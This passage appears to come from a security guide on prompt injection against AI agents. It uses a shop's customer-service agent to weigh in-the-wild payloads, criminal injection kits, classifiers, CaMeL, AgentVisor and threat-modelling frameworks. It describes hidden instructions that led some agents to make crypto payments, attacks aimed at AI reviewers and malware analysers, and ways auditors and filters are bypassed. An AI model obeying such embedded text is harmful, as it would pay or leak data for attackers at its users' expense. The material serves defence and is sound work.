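The best evidence of criminal interest comes from *Notes from Underground*, by the security company Proofpoint, which monitors closed criminal forums. It describes tools on sale from about $150 a month that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions for AI agents. An invitation can appear in the victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant summarising the day's meetings would then read it. Sellers also plan to put instructions in online advertisements.

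This shows that people are building such tools and expect buyers, but not that the tools work or that many people have bought them. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the instructions in one of the PDF files, because of where the seller had put them. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, dates the research to July 2026 and notes that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have had little reason to switch, since deceiving people still works well.

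Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 forums from February to August 2026 and found that mentions of agents, indirect injection and MCP rose by 67%. Jailbreaking was the most common AI topic and grew by about three quarters. But these figures measure discussion, not successful attacks. Ransomware mentions fell by 49% on the same forums, probably in part because of police takedowns and moves to private channels. Skilled criminals also increasingly discuss open-weight models, which they can run themselves after removing the safety training, so they may have less need to jailbreak a commercial chatbot.

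### What people have found in the wild

Hidden instructions are already on public websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google searched an archive of two to three billion pages a month and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Many other injections were pranks or harmless requests, such as asking an AI to write like a bird. The security company Forcepoint ran its own search and saw the same templates on several sites, but neither it nor Google found sophisticated coordinated campaigns.

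Forcepoint published ten examples of prompt injection payloads found in the wild. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one that gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another meant to delete a programmer's files. These are attempts, and a page can carry such text for months before any agent able to act on it reads it, if one ever does.

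The security company Zscaler came closer to measuring success. It found a website that posed as a source of Python software and told visiting agents to pay a small licence fee in cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave 26 language models a payment tool each and had them visit the page in a controlled environment. Four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* adds that the attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Those payments are therefore not evidence that the attack has worked on a real victim.

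Attackers have also aimed injections at AI systems that defenders use. Proofpoint cites a scam page, found by the security team Unit 42, whose hidden text was meant to get an automated reviewer to approve its advertisement. In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* reported that a hacking group had put an injection in a malicious script, presumably so that an AI asked to examine it would refuse. Both are real criminal or hostile uses, and neither required the attacker to take over an agent with valuable tools.

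Attackers also supply malicious tools. Help Net Security describes a campaign called FakeGit, with about 7,600 fraudulent software repositories. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as add-on skills for agents. They spread ordinary malware, so the attack relied on victims installing the tools and didn't require manipulating a model.

### Why nobody knows the true frequency

An operator who wanted to estimate its yearly losses would need at least three numbers: how many outside texts its agent reads ($N$), what share of them are hostile ($h$), and how often a hostile text succeeds ($s$). The expected number of successful attacks is

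$$E = N \times h \times s$$

Laboratory tests estimate only $s$, and only for the attacks tested. Suppose the shop's agent reads 200,000 emails a year, one in 100,000 is hostile, and 5% of the hostile ones succeed. The shop should expect one successful attack every ten years. If criminals begin to buy injection tools and hostile emails become a hundred times more common, it should expect ten a year, even with the same model and success rate. These figures are invented. Nobody has published a reliable value of $h$ for customer service inboxes.

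Counting past incidents doesn't give a reliable success rate either. A successful attack can be hard to notice, as EchoLeak and BodySnatcher showed. A company that discovers an attack may not publish it, while security companies have a commercial reason to publicise every new technique. Even a confirmed success can be ambiguous. For example, the coding agents that ran Tenet's package were responding to a researcher's harmless test.

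The success rate also affects how many people attack. If an injection against the shop pays out once and the sender tells others, the share of hostile emails will rise within days, so last year's count will be a poor guide to this year's risk.

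## Which defences remove an attack path, and which only make it less likely?

The shop can reduce its expected losses by making hostile emails less likely to succeed or by limiting what a successful one can do. A filter that stops 95% of hostile emails cuts the number of successful attacks to a twentieth. If the agent has no refund tool while it reads email, no email can make it issue a refund, regardless of the model or the attacker's skill.

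Defences that remove an attack path rely on ordinary code, which programmers can test and which applies the same rule every time. But each closes only one path. An agent without a refund tool, for example, can still give a clerk a false summary of an email.

### What a classifier costs

An input classifier is usually a small language model that developers train on examples of attacks and ordinary text. It scores each incoming text, and the application deletes or holds any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also more ordinary text.

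In the earlier invented example, 200,000 emails arrive each year and one in 100,000 is hostile. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of honest emails would hold back about 2,000 a year to catch at most two attacks. Somebody has to read those 2,000 emails, or the customers who sent them get no answer.

Russinovich measured this trade-off on 180 AgentDojo cases with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The last column shows how well each agent did on ordinary tasks compared with the same agent without defences.

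| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 100% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as data) | 42.0% | 92.5% |
| PromptGuard-2 (classifier) | 20.5% | 100% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa detector (classifier) | 3.4% | 47.2% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 1.1% | 58.2% |
| Mechanical tool filter | 0% | 10.9% |

The two strictest classifiers stopped nearly every attack but prevented the agent from doing about half of its ordinary work. PromptGuard-2 did not reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack. Under attack, it deleted the whole message that contained the injection, including legitimate information the agent needed, and the agent completed 31% of its tasks, compared with 55% undefended. At the shop, PromptGuard-2 would delete a genuine complaint about a late parcel because of one injected sentence.

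PromptGuard-2 also gave little protection against an attacker who kept rewriting the injection, which agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found for filters in general.

### Changing how the model reads a tool result

CounterSteer, Russinovich's own defence, works inside the model, without attack detection. A model represents each token it reads as a vector, a long list of numbers. Russinovich compared pairs of episodes that differed only in whether the model followed an embedded instruction. The average difference between their vectors gives a direction, $\hat{d}$, associated with obeying such instructions.

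He then tested whether the direction influences behaviour. If it does, subtracting it should make the model follow fewer injections, and adding it should make the model follow more. Four of the five models passed both checks. The fifth already followed every injection in that test, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate.

In use, CounterSteer replaces the vector $h$ of every token in a tool result, at a few of the model's layers, with

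$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d}}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat{d} \rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change, and $\sigma$ measures how much text normally varies along the direction. The fraction and the factor in front of it preserve the vector's length, so only its direction changes. The edit applies to all tool results, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool.

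Across the five models, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%, while the agents kept 93–100% of their ordinary performance. An adaptive attacker with six rounds of rewriting still succeeded in 17.5% and 18.8% of attempts on the two models that Russinovich studied most closely, down from 67% and 73%.

CounterSteer is weakest against parameter manipulation, such as an email that supplies new bank details for a genuine refund. A search through different wordings found one that worked in 13 of 18 cases, compared with all 18 without the defence. This may be because CounterSteer changes how the model reads the email, while in Russinovich's measurements the model's choice of argument became detectable only as it wrote the argument.

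The edit also makes the model worse at some tasks that use the steered text. Scores fell by 10.8 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 15.2 on following detailed instructions, but didn't fall on school mathematics. CounterSteer requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. It also doesn't edit text in the user's message, so it doesn't protect a clerk who pastes in a hostile email.

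### Six thousand emails to one assistant

Training a model to resist prompt injections, including through the instruction hierarchy, also only makes a successful attack less likely. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an informal test of such training. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the file.

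That is encouraging, but the test favoured the assistant in several ways. Irarrázaval had told it not to reply to emails, so an attacker had to overcome that instruction too. Obvious attacks in a batch made it more suspicious of the emails that followed, until Irarrázaval began processing each one separately. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the messages looked like a coordinated security exercise. The attackers were also all trying to get a file of credentials, and Alizadeh and colleagues found that models tend to be less likely to disclose credentials than ordinary personal details like those in the shop's database.

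### A warning that came too late

Manus is an AI agent that can connect to Gmail and warn its user about hidden instructions. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers at Salt Labs got Manus to run code hidden in an email before the agent warned the user. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works.

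Manus detected the attack, but the check finished after the code had run, so the warning could only inform the user of what had happened. If the check had finished before the code ran, it could have blocked the attack.

To run checks before actions, an operator has to know everything that counts as an action. Decoding an attachment or displaying an image can have effects, as EchoLeak showed, even though neither appears on the agent's list of tools. Running a slow classifier alongside the agent to save time is reasonable while the agent only reads text in a sealed environment, but the software must wait for the classifier's result before it carries out a tool call.

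The software must also run exactly what it checked. If a clerk approves a $40 refund and the agent can still edit the amount, the approval does not limit the refund. The refund function should store the approved call and execute that copy.

### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. For example, an application can withhold the email tool while an agent summarises complaints.

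Limiting tools by name is often too crude. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that is only allowed to find and move files. An injection could still make it find a confidential file and move it to a public drive. Tool limits can also be too strict. The tool filter in Russinovich's comparison stopped every attack, but it also stopped nearly all useful work.

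The shop therefore has to restrict what each tool can do, starting with whose data it can reach. In a chat with a signed-in customer, the order lookup can take the account number from her sign-in without letting the model enter a different one. This works only if the shop also follows the rules for tokens and binds handles to users, so that one customer can't use another's credentials.

The software can fix recipients in the same way, for example by sending refunds only to the card that paid for the order. It should email order details to the address saved with the order rather than reply to whoever wrote in, because that person may be the attacker. The agent should not have access to any other customer's records while it writes the email.

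Fixing the recipient doesn't restrict a message's content. The right customer can still receive a false answer or a malicious link, so the code should also remove links to sites that the shop hasn't approved.

### Patterns for separating plans from data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action that could do harm. They describe six patterns for building agents this way, and an application can combine several.

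| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about their own document |
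| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, while another reads untrusted text and has none | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query itself |

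One case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is a furniture retailer's chatbot. A customer can get past a classifier that accepts only questions about furniture by putting a question about sofas and a forbidden request in the same message. They suggest comparing each message with a list of permitted requests and running only the matching one. This also blocks honest customers whose requests nobody anticipated.

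"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable protection while they depend on current language models. Its patterns limit an agent's flexibility so that developers can make firm claims about what the agent can still do.

### CaMeL, step by step

Willison proposed the split between a planning model and a reading model in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison welcomed CaMeL as an exception after two and a half years of very little progress in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

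*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a plan to find Bob's email address in a message channel and send him the time of a meeting.

1. The privileged model, which does the planning, receives the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message. It has not seen anything in the channel.
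2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the channel's messages in a variable and records their source and who may read them.
3. For the second line, the interpreter passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns an email address, and the interpreter labels the address as coming from untrusted messages.
4. Before the third line runs, the interpreter gives a policy the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy is a Python function that allows or denies the call.
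5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the message. Otherwise, CaMeL can block it or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm.

If an attacker posts an instruction in the channel to delete Bob's files, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call a tool or add a line to the plan.

The attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The privileged model won't detect the switch, because it refers to the address only by a variable name. A policy can stop the message by refusing any recipient address that comes from the channel, but it would also refuse Bob's real address, which carries the same label. Only the user can confirm that an address is correct, because the label records only where it came from.

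### What CaMeL leaves open

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) says that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, which was the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper. The revised version gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's claimed guarantee is that no tool call will break the operator's policies, provided that the interpreter works correctly. How much protection this gives depends on what those policies forbid.

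An agent can act on false information even when nobody has tampered with its plan. In Russinovich's tests, the most effective attack on a banking agent was an invented line, containing no instruction, on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. He points out that defences that protect only the sequence of actions explicitly do not aim to prevent this.

CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted. That suits a personal assistant, but the shop's users include dishonest customers, whose requests would go straight to the privileged model. The shop would still need its account checks and refund limits.

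Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that information can leak through the way a plan runs. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits. They also object to the extra model calls and to maintaining a policy for every tool, which could be a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools.

Another problem is timing. CaMeL applies its policies as each call comes up, so a plan may complete four steps before a policy refuses the fifth. The shop's agent could tell a customer that her money is on its way and only then have the refund denied. CaMeLoT, an extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole plan before the first step. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through them. One of its rules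 is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted})\big)$$

$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and a tainted value is one that came from an untrusted source. The rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from such a source. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model revises the plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the number of states finite, so it also rejects some safe plans. CaMeL's own checks must still cover facts that emerge only while the plan runs.

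### AgentVisor: a second model as auditor

AgentVisor also intercepts every tool call before it runs, but a language model makes the decision. The agent reads everything, including hostile text, and proposes a call. The auditing model is given the operator's instructions, the user's request, a trimmed history and the proposed call, but not the original emails or web pages.

The auditor checks whether this assistant should be using the tool at all (suitability), whether the call serves the user's goal (taint), and whether the arguments match the people and details the user specified (integrity). The integrity check should catch a refund to a stranger's account. When Ying and colleagues removed it, the success rate of indirect injections rose to 8.9%.

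If a call fails the audit, the auditor explains why and the agent writes a new one. The agent completed 67% of its tasks under indirect attack when it could correct itself this way, compared with 13% when AgentVisor only blocked bad calls. The agent writes the corrected call from the trimmed history, which omits the hostile text. This reduces the risk of running that call without a second audit, as AgentVisor does.

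| | CaMeL | AgentVisor |
|---|---|---|
| What decides on a tool call | A policy in ordinary code | A language model |
| Security result | No call that breaks a policy, if the software is correct | 0.65% attack success rate |
| Ordinary tasks | 77% completed, compared with 84% undefended | Average loss of 1.45 percentage points |
| Condition on the result | Good policies and an honest user | Hand-written attacks |

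The task figures come from different models and tests, so they don't establish that AgentVisor is the more useful of the two. Its average loss combines a drop of 2.9 points on a direct injection test with no drop on AgentDojo. Every AgentDojo score without an attack is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests that Ying and colleagues used 40 of the 97 user tasks. With so few tasks, a loss of one in a hundred could easily go unnoticed.

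The security figure needs more caution because Ying and colleagues used seven hand-written attack strategies and some messages that told the auditor to ignore its checks. They didn't test an attacker who searches for weaknesses, which is how Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested. Hiding raw emails from the auditor helps, but an attacker may still reach it through the call's arguments, for instance with text that the agent has copied into a reply.

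AgentVisor therefore only makes attacks less likely, even though the software always runs the audit. It also adds about 40% to the time for an ordinary task, and 71% when an indirect attack forces a correction.

### Meta's Rule of Two

An operator can apply a simpler rule before choosing any of these designs. Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025, and Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, covered it in the same post as *The Attacker Moves Second*. The rule says that within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

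- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as approval by a person. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting orders.

The shop's agent always has the first property, since customers and strangers write to it. It could read emails and look up orders, then leave a draft for a clerk to send. Or it could act on its own if it had no access to anything sensitive.

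The rule works only if the shop interprets "sensitive" broadly. An agent that reads email and can call a refund tool has all three properties, because a payment system is sensitive even if the agent handles no private data. A careless reviewer who looked only for private data would count two and approve the agent. Like Willison's conditions, the rule can fail when notes pass from one session to the next.

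Even a permitted pair can cause harm, such as fraudulent links sent in the shop's name. The rule helps spot dangerous combinations early, but the shop still needs limits on individual actions.

### When a person has to approve

Requiring a person's approval combines both kinds of defence. Code can guarantee that no large refund goes out without approval, but the person may still make the wrong decision. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers will approve unsafe actions.

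If one request in 100,000 is hostile, a clerk who approves 300 actions a day, 250 days a year, will see a hostile one about every sixteen months. At twenty seconds each, the approvals take 100 minutes of her day, and she learns from almost all of them that pressing "approve" is correct.

A careful reviewer can also miss an attack that the screen doesn't show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention an agent hiding data in an outgoing email with invisible characters. They add that reviewing an action is harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop. Technical requests are also hard to review, since few people can judge whether an unfamiliar computer command is safe.

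Tallam and Miller propose asking the user for confirmation less often. In their scheme, reading open data needs no confirmation, changes within the user's own files need light confirmation if any argument is untrusted, and payments or outgoing emails need strong approval. This is sensible, although they haven't tested it on CaMeL.

For the shop, code should settle the routine cases and send only exceptions to staff. The approval screen should take the amount, the order and the destination from the database, because the agent's summary may repeat what the attacker wrote. The approval also has to come through a channel the attacker doesn't control, which was missing in BodySnatcher.

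### Planning for some attacks to succeed

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. In his December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, he advises organisations to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds.

OpenAI takes a similar position in its March 2026 post on designing agents to resist prompt injection. It compares the more effective attacks to social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates people into helping. A company can train its staff to recognise a con artist, but it also limits how much any one employee can pay out. OpenAI argues for treating agents the same way, so that manipulation has limited effects when it succeeds.

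Filters and training still matter a lot, because some harms, such as a misleading answer to a clerk, have no clear boundary that code could enforce. Making these harms less likely may be the best protection available. But it is a mistake to rely on filters and training to stop a bad payment that code could have checked.

### What the shop gives up

Designs that plan first suit requests such as "send today's schedule to my boss", where the user has already determined the steps. They are harder to apply to the shop's inbox, because the steps depend on what the customer wants, which isn't known until her email has been read.

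One compromise is to let a quarantined model read each email and return only an order number and one of five labels: late parcel, refund, cancellation, question or other. Code then checks the number against the sender's address and runs a fixed procedure for that label. A hostile email can still cause the model to choose the wrong label, and an attacker who forges the sender's address might trigger an unwanted refund. But the money would go back to the original card, and the email could not affect any other customer's order.

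The drawback is that the shop can't automatically handle requests that don't fit a label. If a customer is willing to keep her dented kettle for half the price and a new lid, her email gets the label "other" and waits for a clerk.

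## How do security frameworks classify these threats?

Published frameworks help security engineers find threats they have overlooked and use the same name for each threat in design reviews, test reports and incident logs. Some frameworks classify threats by the type of harm, and others by the attacker's method or the part of the system that fails, so one hostile email can have several labels.

### STRIDE, one element at a time

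Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999. Each letter stands for a type of threat that violates a property a secure system should have.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A thief uses a customer's session |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes the bank details in a stored refund request |
| Repudiation | Accountability | A clerk denies approving a refund, and no log can settle the matter |
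| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A customer sees a neighbour's address |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of long emails uses up the agent's computing budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A customer issues a refund that only staff may approve |

To apply STRIDE, a team draws a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element. External entities are people and outside systems, such as customers and the courier. Processes are running programs, data stores hold information, and data flows connect the other three. The team marks trust boundaries as lines across the flows.

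It then checks each element against the threats that can affect it. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities, because an attacker can pose as one and the entity can deny what it did. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to data stores and data flows, and repudiation also applies to stores that hold logs. All six threats apply to processes.

A small diagram of the shop's agent might have three external entities, three processes, two data stores and eight flows. That gives $3 \times 2 + 3 \times 6 + 2 \times 3 + 8 \times 3 = 54$ questions. Many take only seconds to answer, and working through the full list keeps the team from skipping the dull ones.

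STRIDE works well for attacks on identity. When the team reaches the customer on its diagram, it has to ask whether someone else could impersonate her, which leads it to consider stolen session identifiers. Asking the same question about an administrator would have exposed the account-linking flaw in BodySnatcher, because an email address was enough to impersonate one. Asking about elevation of privilege at the AI agents could then have drawn attention to the example agent's ability to create new accounts.

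### One sentence under several letters

An injected email is harder to find this way. When the team examines the flow from the inbox to the context window, it can rule out tampering because the email arrives as its author wrote it, disclosure because nobody else has read it, and denial of service because the inbox is working. It can do all this without asking whether the email contains instructions. The team can find the attack only when it examines the model as a process, and only if someone knows that text the model reads as data can change what it does.

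A single attack can fall into several STRIDE categories. For example, a stranger might send a shop's agent a message that looks like a note from a clerk and asks for other customers' addresses. This is spoofing because the message passes for the clerk's, tampering because it changes the agent's task, and elevation of privilege because the agent uses access that the stranger lacks. If the addresses leave the shop, it is also information disclosure.

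Each STRIDE letter calls for a different fix. Spoofing calls for a correct role label on the email, tampering for a plan that the email can't alter, elevation of privilege for a permission check, and disclosure for a limit on recipients. The team should therefore note every letter that applies but record a single threat. Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, recommends STRIDE for finding threats but considers it a poor system for categorising them.

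OWASP notes that STRIDE and similar methods are based on traditional software vulnerabilities, and that teams need to extend them or map them to AI. This applies to the model, but the shop's database, refund function and web application are traditional software, and most of the 54 questions concern parts like these.

### STRIDE-AI and its test

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but defines each one for machine learning. Spoofing means setting up a fake model service to collect users' prompts, and tampering means poisoning a model or its training data. Repudiation means losing track of where an output came from. Information disclosure includes recovering training data through repeated queries, and denial of service includes sending inputs that take a lot of computation to process. Elevation of privilege means bypassing the model's safety training,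 as in a jailbreak.

These meanings help a team of ordinary software engineers notice threats they might otherwise miss, such as poisoned training data. The shop should add them to the original meanings, because a review based only on the new ones would include no question about a thief who poses as a customer.

The framework also sets out six phases of work, from defining the scope to reporting. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried it on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot was built on Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its task, disclosed its system prompt or produced prohibited content.

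Attacks succeeded in 80% of runs. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents and put tags around emails to mark them as data, and the rate fell to 15%.

A fall this large is very unlikely to be chance, but the 15% is imprecise because repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent attacks. If each prompt counts as one attack, for 50 in total, the result is compatible with a true rate between about 8% and 27%. In a category with only ten prompts, a measured rate of 10% could reflect a true rate between about 2% and 40%, so the differences between categories mean little.

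Some of the category rates also can't be exact. The paper gives 85% for one category, but 25 successes in 30 runs is 83.3% and 26 is 86.7%. The researchers may have rounded to the nearest five percentage points.

The attackers did not adapt to the new defences either. Spotlighting, which also marks outside text as data, failed once Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt. The researchers judged success by the chatbot's reply, so a reply claiming to have made someone an administrator could count as a successful attack even if no account had changed.

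More fundamentally, the experiment tested two defences rather than the framework. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz say that STRIDE-AI correctly predicted indirect injection as a critical risk, but a reviewer who had read about EchoLeak would have predicted it too. A better test would give the same system to several teams, some using STRIDE and some using STRIDE-AI, and compare the threats they found. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single sandbox and that their risk scores depend on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study with several assessors to standardise the scoring.

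### The model as a suspect

In the Models-As-Threat-Actors (MATA) method, which Brauchler published for the security company NCC Group in 2024, a team treats the model as a potential threat actor. The team lists everything the model can reach and assumes that anyone who can get text to the model can reach those things too.

Brauchler works through four goals that an attacker might have:

- using the model's access to read or change protected data
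- altering the answers that other users get
- poisoning the training data
- obtaining what the model itself holds, such as secrets in its prompt or its computing power.

He then describes 25 kinds of attack, some of which are easy to overlook with STRIDE alone. In an oracle attack, the attacker extracts information from a system that gives only limited answers. Brauchler's example is a model that rates jokes as funny or unfunny. An attacker can get it to answer yes-or-no questions with those two words and so recover its system prompt letter by letter. The shop could face the same attack if its agent replied only "approved" or "refused", though a limit on messages would slow the attacker down.

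Another attack, format corruption, causes software to misread the model's output. If the shop's agent writes its daily refunds to a comma-separated file, a misplaced comma can move a number into the amounts column.

Designers can still use a model they don't trust. Brauchler describes a factory where a model decides whether conditions threaten someone's life and production must stop. He would keep the model but add fixed checks that stop production under conditions known to be dangerous, even if the model misjudges them.

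The method depends on knowing who the user is. Brauchler recommends limiting the model to what its user may access, but this would not have stopped BodySnatcher because the user appeared to be an administrator. The method also helps little with a hijacked session, where the model works as intended. His paper predates MCP, so a team has to add the protocol's risks on its own.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

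Ken Huang published the MAESTRO framework through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in February 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other agents.

A team looks for threats within each layer and then for attacks that cross layers. For example, an injected email enters through data operations when a search retrieves it. It then influences the foundation model, and the agent framework carries out the resulting tool call. If a different team is responsible for each layer, each may assume that another has dealt with the email. Tracing the email's path through the layers shows where no team has dealt with it.

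OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension to STRIDE for agents and recommends that practitioners consider it. But OWASP did not organise its own list of agentic threats around MAESTRO, partly because a formal method can discourage newcomers. A review of one agent with three tools may not need all seven of MAESTRO's layers.

### OWASP's three lists

OWASP's list of agentic threats is the most detailed of its three lists on AI applications. It had fifteen entries when it came out in February 2025. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16 (abuse of protocols such as MCP) and T17 (supply chain compromise), but it still includes an explanation of why supply chains don't need a separate entry.

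The list comes with questions that help the team identify relevant threats, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory. If it does, the team should consider memory poisoning (T1). In one OWASP scenario, which could apply to the shop, an attacker puts false refund policies into the memory shared by a customer service application's agents, and the other agents then apply those policies.

The categories in this list overlap. OWASP puts "agent hijacking", in which an agent reads manipulated data and then does something unintended, under both tool misuse (T2) and goal manipulation (T6). Two reviewers could therefore correctly file the same injected email under different categories.

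In December 2025, OWASP also published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a shorter list that it describes as a starting point drawn from its wider guidance. In it, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario link most entries to known incidents or demonstrations, including EchoLeak for the first entry.

| Code | Risk | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's task |
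| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool or other outside component is malicious |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False material changes how the agent behaves later |
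| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

A single attack can involve several of these risks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates ASI09 with an assistant that relies on a poisoned memory (ASI06) when it checks a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment complies with company policy, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. This is another reason for an approval screen to take its facts from the database.

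The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers any application built on a language model, including chatbots without tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
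9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means that an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. It was sixth in 2025, when its code was LLM06. Unbounded consumption, which covers uncontrolled use of the model, is now sixth. A test report that cites one of these codes should therefore include the year.

The shop needs both the LLM list and at least one of the agentic lists. OWASP deliberately leaves general model risks out of its agentic threats and refers readers to the LLM list for them. For example, the LLM list includes weaknesses in how an application stores and retrieves documents. Only the agentic lists have a separate entry for a forged message from another company's agent.

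### A ranking by experts and by incidents

OWASP (2026) says its contributors checked the new LLM ranking against thousands of real incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone.

OWASP argues that security teams work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This explanation is plausible, and victims may also fail to notice or report attacks. But the incident counts would look the same if experts had overrated the threat. Injection's first-place ranking is therefore better evidence of what worries practitioners than of which attacks happen most often.

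There is a stronger case for taking excessive agency seriously. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who reviewed the agentic list, says in OWASP's announcement that this is the risk on which expert opinion most clearly matches the record of incidents. Zenity sells security for agents, so it has an interest in the finding, but Bargury advises limiting what a manipulated agent can reach, which the shop can do in its own code.

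Neither kind of evidence shows how the risks rank for a particular business. Misinformation ranks seventh, but it might rank first for an airline whose chatbot quotes fares.

### Techniques, goals and access

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attacks on computer networks, ATLAS is organised into tactics and techniques. Tactics are the attacker's aims at each stage, such as getting in or taking data out, and techniques are ways of achieving them. In October 2025, MITRE and Zenity added techniques for attacking agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory and sending data out through its tools.

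Unlike STRIDE, ATLAS describes an attack as a sequence of events. An investigator could describe EchoLeak as a prepared email, an indirect prompt injection, the collection of internal data and its removal through an image link. The shop can check whether its logs would show each step. A tester can use the same sequence to plan an attack on the shop's agent. But as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz point out, ATLAS doesn't include a procedure for assessing a system.

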